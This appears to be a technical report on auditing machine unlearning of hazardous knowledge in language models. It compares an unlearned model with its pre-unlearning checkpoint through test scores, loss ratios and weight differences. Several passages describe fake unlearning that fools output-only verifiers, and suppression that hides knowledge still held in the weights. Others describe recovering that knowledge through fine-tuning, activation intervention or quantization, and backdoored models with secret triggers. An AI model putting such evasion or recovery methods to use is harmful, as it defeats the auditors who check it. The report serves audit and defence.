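# Auditor Access to a Model's Pre-Unlearning Checkpoint: What It Shows and the Risk of Sharing It

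## Unlearning, its audit and the models involved

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge or data. For example, a developer might try to remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a language model before releasing it. An auditor from outside the developer's team then checks whether the knowledge is gone. The auditor can examine the changed model alone or compare it with a copy saved just before unlearning. The comparison can show more, but the older copy still contains everything the developer wanted to remove.

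A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions on a body of text. The first and by far the most expensive stage, pretraining, uses text on the scale of the public web. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of text, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

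Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers save many checkpoints, and the one that matters for an audit is the original model, the last checkpoint before unlearning.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes facts as spread over many weights and entangled with other facts, so a developer cannot find a single entry for a virus and delete it. Unlearning is therefore usually a kind of fine-tuning. It uses a forget set, which represents the material to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep.

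### Why developers unlearn hazardous knowledge

Research on machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. In *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tie it to the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere. They point out that deleting a person's record from the dataset is not enough, because an attacker can still extract information about it from the trained model. Copyright added a second motive. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) cite lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta among the pressures on developers to remove the effect of particular training data.

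Unlearning hazardous knowledge is a later concern. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can get round refusals with adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that unlearning makes a model safer at a deeper level, since a jailbroken model without the knowledge has little to offer an attacker. A developer that runs its model on servers it controls can also block users. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't block users in this way, and anyone can then fine-tune the model.

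For an auditor, removing a field of knowledge from a model differs from removing a person's records. A deletion request names particular records, so the forget set is exact, whereas nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, where the model should behave as if it had never trained on certain data points, from knowledge-level unlearning, where the model should lose everything that could be derived from the material. At the knowledge level, the forget set often covers only part of the target, because similar information appears elsewhere in the training data. Someone also has to decide which knowledge counts as hazardous. Much biology and most computer security are useful to defenders as well as attackers, and how much of it a public model should keep can't be determined from a dataset.

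The likely attacker also depends on the kind of material. For each kind, Shankar and colleagues identify the weakest result that would still be a meaningful defence. For copyrighted text, they consider it enough for the model to stop reproducing the text, since the complaint is about reproduction. For hazardous knowledge, they require that the knowledge be absent from the weights, because a determined attacker may have them.

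Yoon and colleagues think this difference is large enough to need separate terms. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, and call most work on hazardous knowledge "suppression", "editing" or "alignment". The term is still commonly used for both, but the distinction matters because an auditor has to know which one the developer promised.

### RMU and the WMDP test

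Li and colleagues created a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Because a public list of questions about building weapons would be a hazard, the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge instead. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more hazardous knowledge. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

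The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and RMU picks one of them. It works with two copies of the original model, freezes one and trains the other. On passages from the forget set, training pushes the activations at the chosen layer towards a fixed random direction. On passages from the retain set, it holds them close to the activations of the frozen copy. In symbols, training minimises

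$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. For biology the forget set came from research papers, and the retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

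RMU lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2%. General knowledge stayed mostly intact, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning last. That reasoning does not apply to a model with published weights. RMU and WMDP both date from 2024, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that WMDP is still a standard test for this kind of unlearning.

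### Removal and suppression

A fall from 63.7% to 31.2% could reflect removal, where the knowledge has left the weights, or suppression, where it is still in the weights but kept out of the answers. RMU could plausibly produce either. Li and colleagues saw signs of more than superficial hiding when they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations. On the unlearned model, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This does not prove removal, because the weights may hold knowledge in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and RMU does not change the layers before the ones it trains.

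Someone who can only chat with the model may never notice the difference. The knowledge often returns in a relearning test, where someone with the weights briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the knowledge comes back and how fast.

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but a developer has trained it to refuse, produce gibberish or pick another option. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two kinds of fake unlearning for image classifiers. One retrains only the classifier's final step, which confuses predictions on the "forgotten" class but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The other changes no weights. It recognises the exact images on the deletion list and returns a prediction borrowed from an image that the model never trained on. Verifiers that looked only at outputs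 accepted the fakes about 97% of the time. The second method would be weaker against an auditor of a chatbot, who can rephrase a question, but the first has no such obvious weakness.

A lower score does not always mean better unlearning. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that never trained on the forget set may still answer some questions partly right from general knowledge, whereas a model that refuses every question scores zero. Similarly, a student who has never taken virology can still rule out some implausible options, so the right WMDP score after perfect removal may be somewhat above the 25% expected from random guessing, though no one can tell from the test alone how far above.

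Shankar and colleagues place attenuation between the two, as a middle level where the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but not gone. Their top level, true forgetting, requires a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set, and none of the methods they reviewed reaches it.

### The original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference

That top level brings in a third model. Write $D$ for the training data and $F$ for the forget set. Then

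$$\theta_{\text{orig}} = \text{Train}(D), \qquad \theta_{\text{un}} = \text{Unlearn}(\theta_{\text{orig}}, F), \qquad \theta_{\text{ref}} = \text{Train}(D \setminus F).$$

The three models are the original model, the unlearned model $\theta_{\text{un}}$ that the developer wants to deploy or release, and the retrained reference $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which is trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The strict definition of unlearning therefore compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if $\theta_{\text{un}}$ has the same distribution as $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance. This distance can be measured on the models' weights or only on their behaviour.

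The original marks where the model started, and the retrained reference marks where it should end. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, turned this into a number. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records, applied unlearning to 200 of them, and separately repeated the fine-tuning without those 200. With $L$ for a model's loss on the forget set (how badly it predicts that text), they computed

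$$\frac{L(\theta_{\text{un}}) - L(\theta_{\text{orig}})}{L(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - L(\theta_{\text{orig}})}.$$

A value of 0 means that unlearning has not moved the loss, and a value of 1 means that it has moved the loss exactly as far as retraining did. The required value was at least 0.5 on the forget set and at most 0.2 on the retain set. An auditor with only the original model for comparison can compute the numerator, how far unlearning moved the loss, but not the denominator, how far retraining moved it. The auditor therefore has to judge by other means how far the loss should have moved.

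An auditor can also use the retrained reference to detect faulty tests. Gulati and Wunder used a membership test, which uses a model's loss to infer whether a record was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is chance level, as expected for a record that wasn't in the training data. For one combination of dataset and model, the retrained reference scored 0.257, although it had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. The comparison records were probably the cause, and with better-matched ones the score moved to 0.523. Without the reference, an auditor would have attributed the deviation from 0.5 to the unlearning.

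For knowledge learned in pretraining, this reference usually does not exist, because repeating the pretraining of a large model costs too much and an evaluator rarely knows what was in the data. Gulati and Wunder restrict their audit to fine-tuning for that reason. Even for fine-tuning, according to *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025), an evaluator typically cannot obtain the retrained model.

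The ways around this problem work only in some cases. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, describe a scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that deleting data requires retraining only one of them. Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive for large language models. A developer can also leave hazardous data out of pretraining. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this safeguard on protein models, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes it as effective and selective, though fine-tuning may undo it. A filtered model is the closest thing to a retrained reference for pretraining knowledge, but a developer that has one can release it, so it has much less need for unlearning.

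The original model, by contrast, already exists when unlearning begins, so producing it takes no extra work. It may well stay in use afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security researchers. The original is often the only model available for comparison when an auditor checks the unlearning of hazardous knowledge.

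### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can do with a model depends on what the developer lets the auditor see.

- Output access: the auditor sends inputs and receives the model's answers and their probabilities.
- Internals access: the auditor also receives the activations.
- Weight access: the auditor also has the weights, and can therefore fine-tune the model or copy it.

The literature more often uses the terms black-, grey- and white-box access. The boundaries differ a little. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access to probabilities as grey-box and report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds an in-between case, "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any process on the model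 but cannot copy its weights.

These levels apply to each model separately, so an auditor might hold the weights of the unlearned model while receiving only answers from the original. A two-checkpoint audit measures both models on the same inputs and can do so at any level. Gulati and Wunder's two-checkpoint auditor compares losses, which are computed from output probabilities. Zhou and colleagues give their verifier both models' activations but not their weights.

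The original model makes the audit more informative, but it also contains the hazardous knowledge the developer set out to remove. If unlearning worked, someone who steals the unlearned model gains little of that knowledge, while someone who steals the original gains all of it. Every additional copy of the original must also be protected. Whether an auditor should have access to the original therefore depends on what each comparison between the two models reveals that the unlearned model alone would not, and on whether that comparison requires the original's answers, activations or weights.

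## Test scores measured against the original model

An unlearned model may score 31% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, without having lost much knowledge. The developer may have started with a weak model that scored 34%, or the test may be so poor that every model scores about 31%. The auditor can check both by giving the original model the same test. If the original scores well, the test can detect the knowledge, and the auditor can measure what remains against the gap between the original's score and guessing.

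### Checking that the test can detect the knowledge

Laboratories call this kind of check a positive control. Before trusting a negative result, they run the test on a sample that contains the substance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed a positive control in *Deep Ignorance*, where they trained language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. They trained until the model with the full data reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. If that model had still been guessing, low scores from the filtered models would not have shown that filtering worked. Newer open models score well above chance, and the four in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%.

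A test for leftover knowledge cannot fail any model if it uses too few facts. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and produced 820 unlearned versions. A version failed if it still predicted the unlearned facts significantly better than similar invented facts that nobody had taught the model. With four facts of each kind, the smallest p-value this ranking test can produce is $1/\binom{8}{4} = 1/70$. Because they tested up to 20 models at once, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of about 1/400 or less, so none of the 820 could fail, however much they still knew. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value dropped to 1/4,845, and 498 models failed.

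Yang and Yeung then ran the repaired test on models whose state they knew. The original failed in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, as it should, and the retrained reference passed in 44 of them.

Testing the original can also show that a threshold is too strict. Yang and Yeung initially required a loss of at most 0.5 nats (the usual unit of loss) on the facts a model should keep. The original, which had learned those facts and forgotten nothing, met this requirement in only 4 of the 45 combinations. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed the full set of fixed thresholds, but the retrained reference also passed in only one combination, so the thresholds were too strict.

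An auditor who has only the original model can catch a metric that misses the knowledge, but not one that finds it in every model, because that takes a model without the knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 unlearning metrics on 30 small models trained with the target facts and 30 trained without them. For each metric, it computed an AUC, the probability that a random model with the facts scores higher than a random model without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) ran the same kind of check on 20 metrics and reported a range of 0.65 to 0.97.

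### How much of the original's knowledge remains

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability $c$ of guessing right. Its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (s-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing the unlearned model's $k$ by the original's gives the share of the knowledge that remains:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{un}} - c}{s_{\text{orig}} - c}.$$

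Suppose the chance level is 25% and the unlearned model scores 31%. If the original model scored 65%, $R$ is 6/40, or 15%. If the original scored 34%, $R$ is 6/9, or 67%, and most of the original's limited knowledge remains.

In both cases, the unlearned model knows the answers to 8% of the questions. $R$ therefore measures how well the unlearning worked, not how dangerous the model still is. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to publish cares mainly about what it still knows, but an auditor checking a claim of removal needs to know how much the original model knew.

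RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2%, which gives an $R$ of 16%. If the original had scored 86%, like the best of the newer open models, the same final score would give an $R$ of 10%. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite another RMU model that scored 29.9%, against 64.4% for its original. Its $R$ is 12%, although brief fine-tuning restored nearly all of the original's accuracy.

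A weak original model also makes the ratio unreliable. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so a score of 31% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the original scored 65%, $R$ could be anywhere from 9% to 21%. If the original scored 34%, $R$ could be anywhere from 39% to 94%, a range that runs from decent unlearning to almost none. Error in the original's own score adds further uncertainty.

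$R$ can fall below zero too, because a model that refuses questions or avoids the right answers can score below chance.

### Why the floor may lie above 25%

The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge scores at chance. On WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%.

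This matters a great deal for $R$. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8%, and the one with the strictest filter scored 39.9%. By the formula, the filtered model has 54% of the unfiltered model's knowledge, although the filter removed nearly all the relevant text from its training data. Excluding the 405 questions that all three models had answered from the options alone lowers the scores to 43.2% and 34.7%, but the ratio is still 53%. Some of the filtered model's score above chance may reflect real knowledge that it inferred from ordinary biology. The multiple-choice format probably explains much of the rest, because the filtered models scored at chance when the researchers had them rate each answer separately instead of showing all four together.

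*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses the original's score to estimate a better floor for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In a sample of 128, the researchers judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, which a developer has no reason to remove. The original scored 58%. A model that guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and still gets 58% of the harmless ones right would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

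Their unlearned model scored 37%. With a floor of 25%, that means it kept 36% of the original model's dangerous knowledge, and with a floor of 30%, it kept 25%. If the original could answer all 20 harmless questions, the floor would be about 37%, and none of that knowledge would remain.

The forget set may also miss much of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. *SHRED* (2026) compares WMDP's correct answers with the text that WMDP's creators supply for unlearning. For cybersecurity, only 46% of the answers share a longer keyword with that text. For biology the figure is 93%, but many of the matches are coincidences. A developer could remove everything in the supplied text and still leave a score well above 25%.

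An auditor could measure the floor on a retrained reference model instead of assuming it. If no such model is available, the auditor can at least report $R$ for several plausible floors.

### Testing both models under identical conditions

The ratio isolates the effect of unlearning only if nothing else differs between the two measurements, including numerical precision, which is easy to overlook. Developers and users often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn news articles and Harry Potter novels, using methods that also protect the models' other abilities. On average the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

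*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning changes each weight only slightly, so rounding to 4 bits often gives the old and new values the same number. The quantized unlearned model is then almost the same as the quantized original. The auditor should therefore test both models at the same precision, and repeat the comparison at every precision users are likely to run.

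The scoring rule can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues put an adversarial prompt in front of the WMDP-Bio questions and measured 53.9% when they took the letter (A to D) to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they judged the answer it wrote out. An auditor who scored the original model by letter and the unlearned model by written answer could mistake this difference for an effect of unlearning.

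An adversarial prompt can itself supply answers. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test questions and searched for a string of text that drew the answers out of it. When they put that string before the questions given to a copy of the model without this training, the copy's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A similar rise in an unlearned model's score would therefore not all come from hidden knowledge.

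Two models can also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, audited 263 published image classifiers whose reported scores they could reproduce. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations with a stored mean and variance that are collected during training, not learned as weights. A retrained reference has statistics from the retained data only, while an unlearned model has whatever statistics its unlearning run left.

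Shen and Li recomputed the statistics from retained data ten times for each of 221 models, leaving every weight unchanged. For 47 of the models, accuracy on the forget set rose by more than 1.2 percentage points every time. Eight of the 47 came from a method whose average stayed within that margin, so a good average for a method does not guarantee a good result for the particular model an auditor holds. Across the 263 models, twelve published pass-or-fail verdicts flipped, but only two of those flips held up under both of Shen and Li's further checks.

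The cause was that the stored statistics had gone out of date as the weights changed, not the removed data. Including all of that data in the recomputation changed forget-set accuracy by less than 0.06 points. Current language models generally store no such statistics, so Shen and Li do not extend their numbers to these models. Quantization is the better-documented danger for language models, and its effect is far larger.

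### An audit with both the original and a retrained reference

Gulati and Wunder show what an auditor can do with access to every model, including the original, the retrained reference, and the pretrained base model from which both started. Their loss ratio, which places an unlearned model between the original and the reference, is one part of a longer procedure. They applied the procedure to language models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on research abstracts (a dataset called ArxivMIA) or passages from books (BookMIA), and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

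The audit begins by checking the membership test, which divides a record's loss by its loss under the base model so that a text does not look unfamiliar merely because it is difficult. The retrained reference should score close to 0.5, and Gulati and Wunder accept the test only if its average AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55. The average was 0.47 for both language models with the abstracts, but 0.12 for one and 0.26 for the other with the books, so they rejected the test for the books before judging any unlearning method by it. Where the test is valid, an unlearned model must also score between 0.45 and 0.55.

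A badly damaged model may also score within the band because it treats all text as equally unfamiliar, so the next check is the loss ratio, which Gulati and Wunder call the targeted shift fraction. Its limits are 0.5 for the forget set and 0.2 for the retain set.

Two controls measured how far the fraction moves when nothing is deleted. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different randomness gave about 0. A routine update, which fine-tuned the original on 200 new records, gave 0.13 for the abstracts, about a quarter of the required movement, and 0.06 for the books. An auditor should therefore compare the unlearned model with the checkpoint saved immediately before unlearning, because comparing it with an older one would mix the effects of later updates with those of the deletion.

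The utility ratio checks for collateral damage. It compares perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on text that the model should still handle well:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the unlearned model}}{\text{perplexity of the original}} = e^{L(\theta_{\text{un}}) - L(\theta_{\text{orig}})} \leq 1.10.$$

The limit of 1.10 applies to both the retain set and separate test data. The checks need different models for comparison:

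| Check | Original model | Retrained reference | Pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the membership test | no | yes | yes |
| Membership score of the unlearned model | no | no | yes |
| Targeted shift fraction | yes | yes | no |
| Utility ratio | yes | no | no |

An unlearned model passes only if it clears the membership, shift and utility checks and its training did not break down numerically. An unlearning method passes in a given setting only if the models from all three seeds pass.

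Gulati and Wunder could reach a full verdict on unlearning methods for only one combination, the abstracts with the smaller model. There, exact retraining passed for every seed, but none of the settings they tried for three approximate methods did. One of these methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the forget set worse while training it normally on the retain set. At four of seven strengths, its average membership score fell inside the accepted band. But all four ruined the model, raising its perplexity on retained text to between 13 and 49 million times the original's. Without the comparison to the original, an auditor relying on the membership test would have approved them.

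Averages could also mislead. A later setting met the shift and utility thresholds on average, but only one of its models met both, and none passed the membership check. These failures occurred with particular settings on small models, and Gulati and Wunder chose the thresholds as practical tolerances, so the results do not show that the three methods can never work.

### Identifying the deleted records

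In a separate experiment, Gulati and Wunder compared how well four detectors let an auditor identify which training records the developer had deleted. Two of them use a record's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss on that record fastest.

| Detector | Models needed | Access needed | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under the unlearned model | unlearned only | output | 0.033 |
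| Change in loss from original to unlearned | both | output | 0.067 |
| Alignment of the gradient with the change in weights | both | weight | 0.108 |
| Ratio of gradient sizes in the two models | both | weight | 0.220 |

The change in loss and the gradient alignment performed best in every combination of dataset and model, with AUCs from 0.9936 to 0.9999. Their averages never differed by more than 0.0014, and neither was consistently better. Both require the original model, but the change in loss needs only its output probabilities, so giving the auditor the original's weights brought no measurable benefit on this task.

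High AUCs can still produce many false alarms when deletions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 98% of deleted records and 0.5% of the others. If there is one deleted record for every 100 that were kept, it will on average flag 0.98 deleted records and 0.5 kept ones, so only about 66% of its flags are correct. In general, with a deleted fraction $\pi$, a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

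$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Gulati and Wunder project a precision of 0.365 to 0.793 for the two best detectors when there is one deletion per 100 kept records. They calculated this range from their measured error rates rather than from a trial with real deletion requests.

The detectors were tested on exact retraining, which fully removes the deleted data, so results may differ for approximate unlearning. Detecting a deletion also does not prove that the record's influence was removed, because suppression could also raise the loss on that record. A thief who held both models could use the same comparison to learn which records the developer had wanted to hide.

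### From individual records to hazardous skills

Gulati and Wunder's results concern individual records from a fine-tuning run. A field such as virology has no exact forget set and usually no retrained reference. The auditor can still compute the utility ratio and the change in loss on chosen passages, but can't compute the targeted shift fraction or run the check that validates the membership test. Even a large change in loss on those passages would not show that the model had lost a skill it could have learned from many other texts.

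Results on familiar wording can be especially misleading. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that closely matched the retrained reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. When they reworded the supposedly forgotten facts, the models' loss was on average 2.8 nats lower than it would have been for facts they had never learned, so the knowledge had survived. An auditor therefore needs questions that the developer did not use for unlearning, and should also put them to the original model to confirm that they work.

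Yang and Yeung's test can also fail when a model can infer the forgotten facts from the remaining data. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, the reference model retrained without the forget set still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on that set, because the remaining data made the answers fairly predictable. On new questions of the kind used for comparison, the loss was about 8. The test therefore rejected every unlearned model, since no realistic amount of forgetting would have raised the loss on the forget set to about 8.

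Hazardous biology is probably more like TOFU than like isolated invented facts, because much of it follows from textbook knowledge that a developer wants the model to keep.

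## Comparing weights before and after

Test scores depend on which questions an auditor thinks to ask. An auditor who has the weights of both models can also compare them directly, by subtracting one set from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{un}} - W_{\text{orig}}.$$

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, several to a layer. To compare two checkpoints, an auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other, entry by entry. The resulting weight difference records everything that changed between the two checkpoints. Computing it requires both complete sets of weights, the most a developer can be asked to provide, but no test questions or forget set.

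### Size, location and direction

The usual measure of how far unlearning moved the weights is the distance $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It doesn't show how those changes affected the model.

The auditor can also look at which layers changed. RMU, for example, trains only three layers, so the weights in all the others should be identical before and after. If a developer reports using RMU but every layer changed, the developer must have done something else as well.

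The directions of the difference can reveal more. A matrix $W$ turns the activations $a$ that enter it into the output $Wa$, so unlearning changes that output by $\Delta W a$. This change may be large for some inputs and negligible for others. Singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts the inputs by how strongly the matrix acts on them. It finds the input direction that the matrix stretches most, then the most stretched direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Take a tiny weight difference:

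$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 1)$ gives the output $(20, 0)$, while $(1, -1)$ gives $(0, 2)$. Both inputs have length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the matrix multiplies the length by about 14.1 in one case and 1.41 in the other. These two factors are its singular values. In general,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values in descending order, the $v_i$ are the input directions and the $u_i$ are the matching output directions, all of length 1. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole difference, here $200 + 2 = 202$. The top direction accounts for 99% of that, so an auditor could describe this difference quite well with one direction. A real matrix has thousands, and the method is useful if a few of them dominate.

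These directions probably reflect the material used in training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) explains why in the simplest case, where gradient descent trains a matrix on a single input $v$. Every step adds a matrix of the form $g v^{\top}$, so the total difference has only one direction, and its input side is $v$. A forget set contains many passages, but they share a subject and probably produce similar activations.

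### Detecting inputs that activate the difference

Zhong and Raghunathan based a monitoring method, WeightWatch, on this idea. For two matrices in each layer, it takes the top 20 output directions of the weight difference. As the unlearned model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) It then flags any later input whose cosine similarity with a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

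The false-alarm rate falls as the number of ordinary conversations grows. The $n$-th conversation has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on three published models, using about 30,000 conversations per model with the erased topic filtered out. Each time, they subtracted the weights of the original model, as it was just before unlearning.

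| Unlearned model | Erased topic | Queries on the topic flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | the Harry Potter books | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Who's Harry Potter is a model fine-tuned on altered facts about the books. Circuit Breaker disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests, so it is closer to safety training than to removing knowledge.

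A flag shows that the topic still activates the change made by unlearning. Suppression would produce this result, because the old knowledge would stay in place and an added mechanism would divert the activations whenever the topic came up. But a flag alone doesn't prove suppression, because removing the knowledge would also change the weights that process the topic.

Cancelling the diversion gives much better evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan did this by subtracting the part of the RMU model's activations that lay along the flagged directions while it ran. The model's WMDP biology score rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% for the original model. The ratio $R$, the share of the original's knowledge that remains, rose from 16% to 81%. General knowledge hardly changed. The intervention adds no biology knowledge, so the recovered answers must come from knowledge that was still in the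 unlearned weights.

In cybersecurity, the model regained only 39% of the points it had lost. The biology result also required narrower ranges, which flagged more inputs and raised the false-alarm rate to 8.54%. With the full ranges, the biology score reached only 39.7%.

For Who's Harry Potter, WeightWatch flagged 91% of the queries, but the same intervention restored little knowledge. Asked about Aragog, the giant spider in the books, the model now mentioned Harry Potter but named R.L. Stine as the author and placed the spider on a planet called Hexaria. The intervention had restored a great deal of knowledge in the model with the lowest flag rate, so an auditor can't use the flag rate to estimate how much knowledge remains. A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another method might recover it.

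The auditor may not need to know the erased topic in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the ordinary conversations that matched the directions most strongly. For the model meant to forget Harry Potter, many were about him. For the RMU model, one was a news article about West Nile virus, which the model answered with gibberish, so unlearning had evidently affected harmless material too. A thief looking for what the developer wanted to hide would learn just as much from the weight difference.

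### WeightWatch without the original model

Because the original model's weights are the hardest part to share, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without them, applying SVD to the fine-tuned model's weights alone. They tested this version on five models with backdoors, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They did not test it on any model that had undergone unlearning.

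With the weight difference, WeightWatch flagged at least 99% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger in all five models, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Without it, WeightWatch flagged 100% in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the fifth. The false alarm rate rose to about 10% in all five, so the method did no better than random flagging on the fifth model.

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the main cause is noise from the models' random starting weights. Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including that noise and most of what pretraining added. Without the original, an auditor could not tell in advance whether the method would work on a given model. Unlearned models may also be harder to audit than these five, because a backdoor responds to a fixed string, while a topic can come up in many forms.

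### What rounding reveals about small changes

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back most of the targeted knowledge, probably because many weights had changed too little to round to a different number. The minimum change needed for that depends on the precision.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, which depends on the number of bits and the largest weight in the block. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. *QUAIL* (2026) calls such a range a bucket. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket, a change of size $\delta$ smaller than the step moves it into another bucket with probability $\delta/\text{step}$. A change of 0.5 would alter 2% of the rounded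 weights at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits. This fits the experiments, in which rounding to 8 bits restored almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small changes to the low learning rates developers use for unlearning, which keep each training step small. Common benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, while the rate for training Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. Small steps protect the model's other abilities, but they also leave its weights very close to the originals.

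In their results, one unlearned model scored 28.9 at full precision and 50.1 at 4 bits on questions about the news articles it was meant to forget, close to the original model's 54.4 at 4 bits. A control model, retrained without those articles, rose only from 33.1 to 36.0. Rounding the weights did not give the control this knowledge, so the unlearned model must still have held it.

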